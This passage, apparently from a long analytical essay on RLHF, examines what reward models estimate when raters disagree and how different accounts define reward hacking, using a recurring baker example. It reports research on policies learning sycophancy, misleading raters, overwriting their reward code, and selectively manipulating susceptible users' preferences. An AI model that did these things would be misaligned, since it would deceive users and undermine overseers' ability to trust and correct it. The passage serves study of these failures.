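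Another reply is to fix the conditions of reflection in advance. A developer could specify that raters get ten minutes, the cost table and a short case for each response, in random order, and define the target as the verdict they then reach. Existing studies have set some conditions of this kind. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked raters to imagine someone following the advice consistently over the next few months. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. Their results also support collecting verdicts separately, because majority votes taken after the debates were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before, whereas discussion did not improve on what people had concluded alone.

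A critic can object that this makes the target exact only by definition, as the disposition account does, and that a developer could choose whichever procedure gives convenient answers. Committing to the procedure before seeing any labels limits that choice somewhat. The developer can also defend many of the conditions without knowing which verdict they make more likely. Raters should hear both sides, and, as in Liang and colleagues' simulations, the information should not come from the assistant whose response they are judging.

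Those rules do not determine which facts belong in the packet. A developer who includes the cost table but leaves out the coach's experience with discouraged beginners has already made a judgment about what a good business adviser should consider. Raters cannot justify that judgment by reflecting, because they start from the packet.

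## What does a reward model estimate when raters disagree?

Raters who know the same facts and have thought about them for as long as they like can still want different things. Developers usually fit one score to all the raters' labels anyway, and that score may estimate something nobody chose as a target.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, and A is worth 1 unit more to each of them. The other 40% prefer B by 5 units. Economists call this kind of worth utility. If all raters pick the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

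score of A − score of B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

average utility of A − average utility of B = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The reward model scores A higher, although B is better on average by 1.4 units. The scores would be the same even if the minority preferred B by 500 units, because a label records which response someone prefers but not by how much.

Average utility isn't necessarily the right target. It treats one person's unit of utility as equal to another's, which is hard to justify. A developer might also have good reasons to side with the majority. But a developer who uses the standard fit here sides with the majority without deciding to.

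Real raters don't always choose the same way, and this changes the result. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, so that people with the mild preference for A pick it 73% of the time and people with the strong preference for B pick it 99% of the time. A's share falls to 44%, and the fitted score now favours B by 0.24. This inconsistency is useful because people are less consistent when they care less, but it no longer helps once everyone cares enough to choose reliably. If the two preferences were 5 and 25 units, A would win 60% of comparisons again, while B's lead in average utility would grow to 7.

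### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind, or the day of the week. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the reward model's input doesn't identify the rater, the model learns to score that information low, even though omitting it seriously harms the few low-income users and only saves the others a little time.

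If every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the reward model's fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The rankings match because the best-fitting model predicts the same number of wins for each response as that response had in the data, so a response with more wins needs a higher score.

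The ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. That is roughly how the quality account pictures disagreement. The match can fail when some responses divide raters more than others do, as in this example from the paper:

| Response | Value to raters | Average value | Average chance of beating the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
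| X | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

X has the highest average value and beats each rival 60% of the time, but Y gets the highest score because it beats Z 90% of the time. The best-fitting scores put Y about 0.15 ahead of X, which implies that Y wins 54% of their direct comparisons, when it actually wins 40%.

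The order also depends on which pairs the developer shows to raters. If nobody compares Y with Z, the scores can fit the remaining labels exactly, and X comes out 0.41 ahead of both Y and Z. If Y–Z pairs make up a fifth of the comparisons, and X–Y and X–Z pairs make up two fifths each, X and Y tie, even though the raters' preferences are the same. In practice, the mix of pairs depends on what the developer's models happened to write and which responses went to raters, so chance in sampling can determine which response a policy learns to produce.

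Raters who understood this could exploit it. When all pairs are compared equally often, X would overtake Y if just over a tenth of all raters, drawn from those who like X best, falsely said they preferred Z to Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count.

When raters disagree, no fitting method can reliably determine from preference labels alone which response has the higher average value. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while response B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the other half, its average would be −1. Raters who always choose the response they prefer would split evenly in both cases, so the labels would not distinguish them.

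### How much average utility can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far a trained policy's average utility can fall below the best achievable in the worst case. They assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that each person chooses between responses with some randomness, following their own Bradley-Terry model. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the policy's average utility, so a distortion of 2 means that the policy achieves half of the best achievable average.

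Some loss is unavoidable. If raters would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, and each gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3. For example, 2.3% of raters might value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's faint one, so the labels split evenly on every pair. The special response is worth 2.3 times as much on average as any other, but it can't be identified from the labels.

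RLHF can do worse than this minimum. For the same raters, its distortion is at most 5.5 if there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. When the policy is kept close to that model, as it is in practice, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially as raters become more decisive.

The proof uses a popular, a decent and a niche response. Most raters love the popular one, slightly like the decent one and get nothing from the niche one, which a tiny minority loves. Nearly all comparisons involve the popular response. The niche response wins slightly more of these than the decent one does, because a few raters love it, so it gets a higher score. But the starting model almost never writes the popular response, so the policy is limited to the other two. It produces the niche response, which is worthless to almost everyone.

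If the developer's choices of the two responses in a pair are also correlated, the possible loss has no limit. This matters for Arena, which fits the same formula to its users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases over all mathematically possible populations, and Gölz and colleagues did not estimate the loss for any real group of raters. In PRISM-X, people liked a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings almost as much as a personalised one, so typical losses on everyday requests may well be small. The worst cases are more worrying for requests like the one about Pell Grants, where a few people have far more at stake than the rest.

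### Confident scores on divisive pairs

A reward model that predicted raters' choices well would at least score two responses similarly when raters were divided between them. Zhang and colleagues found that existing reward models don't do this reliably. They trained one on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, combined across raters. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when nobody opposed the majority's choice, 1.34 when raters strongly favoured opposite responses, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. The model therefore scored strong disagreements much more like clear preferences than like ties.

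Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen divisive pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. The rate for Bradley-Terry models was between 44% and 49%, and guessing would give 50%, so their score gaps did not help identify disagreement. Part of the failure is therefore that these models did not learn to predict which kinds of response divide people, even when the training labels contained the split.

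AI judges picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One did so in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When raters were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

### What happened, or how good the decision was

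Raters with identical values can also give opposite labels if they are comparing different things. Much of the early research on learning from preferences used short clips of an agent moving through a simulated world. The usual assumption was that raters prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the agent's decisions instead. Their measure is regret, which in a world without chance is:

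regret = best achievable from the start − (reward during the clip + best achievable from the end)

In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car already heading for a wall swerves and is only scraped. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within a clip, is 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second, so a rater who compares partial returns prefers the car that is about to crash. The first clip has a regret of 100, because the car started out safe and can no longer avoid the wall. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still possible.

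The two readings differ further when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take nothing or gamble on a coin toss, where it wins a prize or loses 10 points. Gambling is the better decision if the prize is 11 points and the worse one if the prize is 9. A rater who judges outcomes will rank winning first, taking nothing second and losing last in both cases, so even perfectly consistent labels would not show whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges decisions would prefer both gambling clips to taking nothing when the prize is 11, including the clip where the agent lost, and would prefer taking nothing when the prize is 9.

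Knox and colleagues collected labels from people who watched clips of a delivery agent on a grid, and regret predicted the labels better than partial return did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses a third possibility, change in expected return, which counts both luck and the agent's start and end positions. Judging text may be quite different from judging a delivery route, so the delivery experiment is only weak evidence about language models.

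For a single answer that ends a conversation, regret and partial return give the same label, since both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows. The two labels can differ in the middle of a conversation. Suppose the baker had not included a cost table, and one response offers general marketing tips while another asks what each box costs to make. The tips give more immediate help, but asking may be the better decision because it leads the baker to discover the $4 loss. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous requests, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A judge that counted only immediate help would produce such a gap, though the broader answers may also have been better.

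*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. If raters judge decisions, a reward model's score estimates how much worse a response is than the best one available at that point. Developers typically train a chatbot to maximise the score of each response without adding the scores of later ones. This makes sense if the score rates a decision, because the rating already takes the future into account. The same code is hard to justify if the score is a reward for what happened, because later rewards should count too.

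The difference matters in practice if a developer adds up scores over a whole conversation. The arbitrary zero point is harmless when comparing responses to one prompt, but here it affects behaviour. Adding 1 to every score would reward the policy for keeping the conversation going, and subtracting 1 would reward it for ending early. Knox and colleagues saw this kind of bias in small grid worlds. In most of 1,080 runs, treating the ratings of decisions as rewards made no difference to performance. In 73 of the 75 runs where it did, they could predict whether it would help or hurt from two things: whether the agent could earn a positive total by moving in a loop, and whether the best policy would ever finish.

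### Whether the agent can follow through

Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters instead rely on what they believe the agent can do, and that the right label depends on what the agent will be able to do after training. For example, an excellent driver should take a short road along a cliff, but a poor driver should take the long way round. A rater who overestimates the driver will label the cliff road as better, and training on that label may cause the car to go off the cliff.

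An ideal rater here is one whose beliefs lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available pairs. In a simplified setting with noiseless labels, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in value, where γ is the agent's discount factor for each further step into the future. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point could reduce the policy's value by up to 10 points.

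In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 when the rater knew this and 1.71 when the rater thought it did so 30% of the time. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 when the rater knew this and −8.45 when the rater thought it never did. Accuracy did not always help, since an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 1.47 when the rater knew this and 3.11 when the rater thought it never did.

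They also tested whether beliefs affect human labels. Participants watched a simulated car drive either well or badly, then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen bad driving favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of 259 participants and only their extremely confident answers, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain.

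The same issue could arise when raters compare a small patch to a program with the first step of an ambitious rewrite. The rewrite is better only if the model can finish it. A label that was right for last year's model could be wrong for its successor, even if the rater's values and the two responses stay the same.

### Remedies and the targets they assume

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The simplest version predicts an average and a spread, and a wide spread suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the other criterion, so that a reward model could not infer the criterion from the prompt. Predicted averages explained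 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harm labels alone, and 53% for the two mixed.

The spread also lets a developer be cautious. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time, but 13% when each response was scored by the bottom 1% of its range. With that rule, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the rule, which avoids responses that do badly on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

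Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on ties and preference strength, and by accounting for the fact that raters judge similar responses alike. On MultiPref, their version ranked a pair that raters disagreed on as more divisive than one they agreed on 62% of the time, and it predicted individual labels as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model. The ranking is useful for choosing pairs to examine, but far too unreliable for deciding automatically which ones to discard.

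A distributional model doesn't recover average utility either. If it assumes bell curves, it can fit A winning 60% of comparisons only by giving A the higher average, so it still favours A in the example at the start of this section. A cautious developer needs even more information. B might be worth 0 to everyone, while A is worth 1 to the majority and −5 to the minority. Or A might be worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth −1 to the majority and 5 to the minority. The developer should choose B in the first case and A in the second, but raters would give the same labels in both. Comparisons with other responses may help distinguish the two cases.

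Other remedies aim at different targets:

| Method | What it aims for | What it needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average raters' numerical scores | Highest average utility | A point means the same to every rater |
| Nash learning from human feedback | A policy that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of comparisons | Winning comparisons is what matters |
| Fit a reward model to each group of similar raters and maximise the lowest score | The best result for the worst-served group | Several labels per rater, and scores comparable across groups |

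Averaging scores would favour B by 1.4 units if raters reported their utilities accurately. It would also give the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Nash learning would choose A, because A wins the vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that, whichever pairs the developer samples, Nash learning still achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, which is about 2.3 for the raters described earlier. Maximising the lowest score protects minorities, but it can let a very small group with unusual wishes decide the result for everyone, so the developer first has to decide which groups should count.

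Developers can record some hidden context. If raters are applying two criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, developers can note which one each label refers to, fit a separate score for each criterion, and choose the trade-off between them explicitly.

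## What does each account predict about reward hacking?

Accounts that differ on what a reward is meant to measure also differ on which behaviour counts as reward hacking and how a developer should stop it.

### Two gaps between the score and the target

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates what a developer wants, what people reward when they rate responses, and what the training reward scores. In its programming task, the researchers wanted programs that passed every test for a problem, which averaged about 34 tests. The people rating the programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each time, so the researchers imitated them with a training reward that checked the two simplest tests. A program that fails on very large numbers could still get high scores from both the raters and the training reward.

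We can call the gap between what is wanted and what raters reward "rater error", and the gap between what raters reward and what the reward model scores "model misfit". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) identifies both problems but studies only model misfit, because its experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Its example of rater error is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

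Suppose the policy can give the baker one of three answers. The honest one points out the $4 loss on each box, the flattering one praises the plan, and the padded one offers two pages of general business advice. The table shows each answer's score out of 10.

| Answer | Wanted value | Raters' score | Reward model's score | Rater error | Model misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
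| Flattering | 4 | 7 | 7 | +3 | 0 |
| Padded | 2 | 3 | 8 | +1 | +5 |

A policy that maximises the reward model's score gives the padded answer, which raters dislike. If the developer collected labels on padded answers and retrained the reward model until it matched the raters perfectly, the policy would switch to the flattering answer. This would raise the wanted value from 2 to 4, but more labels of the same kind couldn't raise it further. The policy will give the honest answer only if the raters judge better, for instance because they have read the cost table.

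Raters plausibly favor flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

Real training also penalises movement away from the starting model, which makes the two gaps harder to tell apart. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, for an average wanted value of 4.7. With the original reward model and a penalty strength β of 1, the best policy gives the padded answer 67% of the time, and the average falls to 3.0. With the perfect reward model and the same β, the average rises to 5.0, because the policy drops the padded answer faster than the honest one. If the developer then halves β, the policy gives the flattering answer 88% of the time and the average falls to 4.5, lower than before training. A wanted value that rises and then falls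 therefore doesn't prove misfit, since an exact copy of the raters' judgement can produce the same pattern.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising score with falling task performance as a sign of over-optimisation but not a full definition, because a policy may exploit an error from the start or raise its score without doing worse work. According to the paper, the size of the gap also depends on the units. The table uses a common scale for convenience, since preference labels fix only the differences between scores. The rankings are safer to interpret. Raters rank flattery above honesty, and the reward model scores padding above both.

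A developer can check for misfit by showing optimised responses to new raters. If the raters dislike responses that the reward model scored highly, the model has predicted their preferences wrongly. Wen and colleagues consider this the less dangerous failure, because people who recognise bad output can reject it. If the raters approve of the responses, the developer needs some other measure of what is wanted.

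Averaging the scores of several reward models is a partial test. Errors that only one model makes tend to cancel out, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a policy can still exploit the errors the models share. If padding no longer raises the average score, misfit was probably responsible. If it still does, the cause is unclear, because shared errors can come from similar data and architectures as well as from the raters.

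### Which gap counts as hacking?

On the quality account, both gaps lead to hacking, because the padded and flattering answers both score better than they deserve, wherever the error arose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes this view, describing verbosity, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as ways to exploit a single gap between the training reward and the true objective. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly divides the reward into true acceptability and a "spurious" feature favoured in the preference data. Treating the gap as one quantity simplifies the mathematics, but doesn't show whether the developer should fix the reward model or the raters' judgement.

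Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the quality account into a prediction about which qualities a policy will neglect. For any quality that the evaluation covers, their index is:

distortion = λ × (weight in the reward / weight wanted) + (1 − λ)

Here λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the policy. Suppose the developer gives accuracy a weight of 3 and pleasantness a weight of 1, but the reward gives each a weight of 2. If λ is 0.5, the index is 0.83 for accuracy and 1.5 for pleasantness, so we should expect the policy to put less effort into accuracy than the developer wants and more into pleasantness. A quality that the evaluation misses has an index of 0.5, the lowest possible for this λ. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, some distortion is unavoidable whenever the evaluation covers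 fewer qualities than the developer cares about.

The prediction depends on the wanted weights, which Wang and Huang suggest getting from experts or user studies. If the raters weigh accuracy and pleasantness equally, and the developer treats their weights as the wanted ones, both indices become 1 and the account no longer predicts sycophancy, even though the policy's behaviour would be the same.

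On the disposition account, a high score is reward hacking only if the reward model misfits what raters favour. The padded answer therefore counts as hacking, but the flattering one doesn't, because a reward model that scores flattery at 7 has accurately learned what raters favour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, come close to this position when they describe sycophancy as "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. But they also call it a failure mode, define it as endorsing a user's false belief, and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Their description of the cause fits the disposition account, but the penalty assumes a different target. Someone who held the account consistently could justify the penalty only by pointing to other dispositions, such as what customers choose after flattery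 has cost them money.

A reward model that learns preferences accurately does not always favour the kind of answer that usually wins. Shapira and colleagues show that strong preferences in a few comparisons can outweigh mild ones in many. Suppose agreeing with the user wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the remaining pair. The average log-odds of agreement winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward slightly favours correcting the user on average, even though agreement wins most pairs.

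The considered-judgement account counts rater error as hacking if the raters would correct it with more time or information. It therefore predicts more hacking where work is hard to check. A rater can check a quotation in seconds but may need an hour to find a flaw in a long program, so training should leave more errors in long programs than in quotations. The overestimation error that Lang and colleagues describe, where a rater rewards a hidden failure, fits this prediction. They also note that if a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves, which is unrealistic, the rater's feedback would be right on average even if the rater never saw the work. This suggests that telling raters how often a policy conceals failures could reduce the reward for concealing them.

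Where there is a correct answer, the considered-judgement account and the quality account are hard to tell apart. Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically establish what is wanted by asking several experts to judge without a time limit, which uses considered judgement as a stand-in for quality. If careful experts share a mistake, an answer that exploits it is hacking on the quality account but not on the considered-judgement account, unless better information would change the experts' minds.

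Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Giving raters the correct fact should correct the false belief, but they may still favour agreement out of kindness.

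If raters construct their preferences during the task, reward hacking should exploit wording and layout. A policy could raise its score with headings, bold text or a confident opening, because these features stand out when the rater chooses. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has a category for raising a score through keywords, formatting or length without improving the substance. That definition applies only if raters have some standard of substance. When they have no view, as may happen with a routine greeting, there is no standard for the policy to fall short of, and the score is uninformative.

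On the role-standard account, a response is hacking if it breaches the assistant's norms and gets a high score. The flattering answer is hacking if an assistant should warn the baker about the loss, even if raters would still prefer the praise after thinking it over for an afternoon. Agreeing with the user is not in itself a breach, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) considered whether the user's claim was valid when grading responses in three preference datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so simply counting agreeable responses would have overstated the problem.

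Some behavior is reward hacking under every account. For example, a policy that overwrites the code computing its reward is hacking because its score no longer depends on what raters think or on how good the response is.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

| Account | Where hacking should be most common | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Where raters or the reward model overlook the property | Improve the property without changing the style, and see whether scores rise |
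| Disposition | On responses unlike the ones raters labelled | Show optimised responses to new raters under the original conditions |
| Considered judgement | Where checking takes the most time or expertise | Give a random half of raters more time and tools, and compare the change in approval on easy and hard checks |
| Constructed preference | Where raters have no settled view | Keep the content but change the layout, order or wording of the question |
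| Role standard | Where the pleasant response differs from the proper one | Ask some raters what they would like to receive and others what meets a written standard |

In the baker example, new raters would score the padded answer at 3 again, and every account would call it hacking. They would also score the flattering answer at 7 again, so the disposition account would not call that hacking. The other tests are meant to find out why raters give it a 7. If the score dropped to 4 once raters had the cost table and ten minutes, the original score was a mistake by their own standards. If it stayed at 7, but raters who were asked what a good business adviser should say gave it a 4, the raters were rewarding something they did not consider proper. If the score fell after the developer removed the headings, that would suggest the layout had helped create the preference.

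These results could occur together, since a single answer can be attractive, hard to check and nicely formatted. The tests also need a comparison group of raters who repeat the task without extra time or a new layout. Even then, a fall in approval after checking would support the quality account as much as the considered-judgement account. Questions whose answers nobody could have known at the time, such as forecasting questions, would help to separate the two accounts, because careful raters might have approved a well-argued forecast that turned out to be false.

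### When a policy changes what raters prefer

All these tests treat the raters' preferences as fixed while the policy changes. But a policy can also raise its score by changing those preferences. On the disposition account, the preferences are the target, so changing them to favour the policy's responses closes the gap without making the responses any better.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob. An AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the totals if the system shows him conspiracy theories three times.

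| Whose ratings count | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is each time | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last row, because raters judge a response after reading it. If the response has persuaded a rater of something, the label records what the rater thinks after being persuaded. One exposure would be enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile by that measure, but it would take at least three if we added up his ratings at each moment.

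Using only Bob's starting preferences would avoid this result, but would also prevent him from changing his mind for good reasons. This approach can also make a person miserable. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so a system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry, which he then hates. They compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings should count, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their strictest rule allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case prevents the system from ever acting.

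Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was legitimate. If the system had encouraged Bob to exercise, his ratings could have followed the same pattern, and most people would have approved. The considered-judgement account gives grounds for rejecting the believer's ratings if they rest on false information, but it has to explain why one version of Bob is a better judge than another. On the role-standard account, a norm against manipulating users would make the first exposure wrong, whatever Bob came to think of it. But norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods that target a fixed set of values and so miss changes in society.

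People's preferences about AI shift as they use it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a Llama model that sought or avoided a relationship with the user to different degrees. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between the two kinds. Labels from a first conversation would therefore have overstated how much people went on enjoying the relationship-seeking versions.

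Participants grew more attached even as their enjoyment declined. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A developer who wants to train on what users favour would have to choose between what users enjoy and what they want to continue.

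*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that a single five-minute conversation with an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including people who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. The shift alone doesn't show that the AI manipulated participants, because some may have reasonably changed their minds after learning that the AI was better than they expected.

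A policy may also influence only the people who are easiest to influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated feedback. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when only 2% of users were susceptible. They behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who looked at average ratings could easily miss the problem.

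*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers measure and govern how using AI shapes people's preferences. Developers would still need a standard for acceptable influence, and they cannot get one from the preferences that AI has already influenced.

### Harmless and useful reward errors

Some reward errors are harmless, and a few help. In the baker example, suppose the reward model underrates flattery and scores the three answers 6, 5 and 3. The policy now picks the honest answer, because the model's error cancels the raters' error. If a developer corrected the reward model to match the raters, the policy would go back to picking the flattering answer.

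Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, identify a less obvious benefit, which arises even when the reward model and the policy's aim differ on just one response. In the usual training method, the push towards a response depends on how common it already is:

push = probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

Suppose the reward model gives every answer its wanted value, which is 8 for the honest answer, 4 for the flattering one and 2 for the padded one. The policy starts by giving these answers 1%, 39% and 60% of the time, so the average score is 2.84. The push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. This is 0.01 × 5.16, or about 0.05, for honesty and 0.39 × 1.16, or about 0.45, for flattery. Training therefore moves the policy mainly towards flattery, although every score is right.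 If the reward model wrongly scored flattery at 2, the push towards it would become slightly negative, and training would move the policy towards the honest answer instead.

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can delay training arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They also describe two kinds of scoring error that usually have little effect on training. The first is a wrong score below the policy's average, which rarely leads the policy to give that response more often and matters only if the response was in fact one of the best. The second is a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never gives.

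Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but the idea has some practical value. The usual accuracy test for reward models counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues modified the test to ignore wrong rankings in which the rejected responses scored below the policy's average. The modified test was usually better at predicting which of 13 reward models would train the best policy, but its correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

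They also trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. In other cases, half credit worked better.

Whether a reward model's error is useful depends on the target. Underrating flattery helps if the developer wants the honest answer. On the disposition account, flattery is the best answer because raters score it highest, so the same error would lead the policy away from the target. Shang and colleagues did not test this in their experiments with reward models, since they used another reward model as the truth.

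Better performance after training is also weak evidence that a reward measured the right thing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that random rewards, or rewards for format alone, can improve performance in some settings because of what the starting model had already learned and how the training method works.

A harmless error can also become harmful as the policy becomes more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what is wanted. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities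 by the right amount produces valuable results. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare responses has a related limit. It holds only if a wrongly scored response is rare enough at the start of training, and the highest initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

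## What happens when models are optimised against preference labels?

To find out which gap a policy exploits, researchers need to track, during optimisation, the reward model's score, raters' opinion of the responses, and an independent measure of what is wanted. Human ratings are expensive, so the first careful measurements used a model in place of the raters.

### Over-optimisation with a model as the judge

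*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the standard picture of over-optimisation. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained other reward models, called proxies, on these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and checked how the gold score changed.

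The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N selection, this depends only on N, and the gold score follows a simple curve:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

gain in gold score = a × √KL − b × KL

The values of a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when KL is 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 raises KL to 10 and cuts the gain to 0.66. The researchers chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted their results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve that also peaked, and it moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain.

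Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If a proxy's errors are independent of the true values and have the same variance, the gold score should rise about half as much as the proxy score and never drop. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping the optimisation earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

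This fits the disposition account's prediction that hacking should be most common on responses unlike those that raters labelled. But it doesn't favour that account over the others, because the fall counts as a failure under those too. The experiment measured only misfit and couldn't reveal rater error, because the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results. If that model had scored flattery highly, the researchers would have counted flattery as success.

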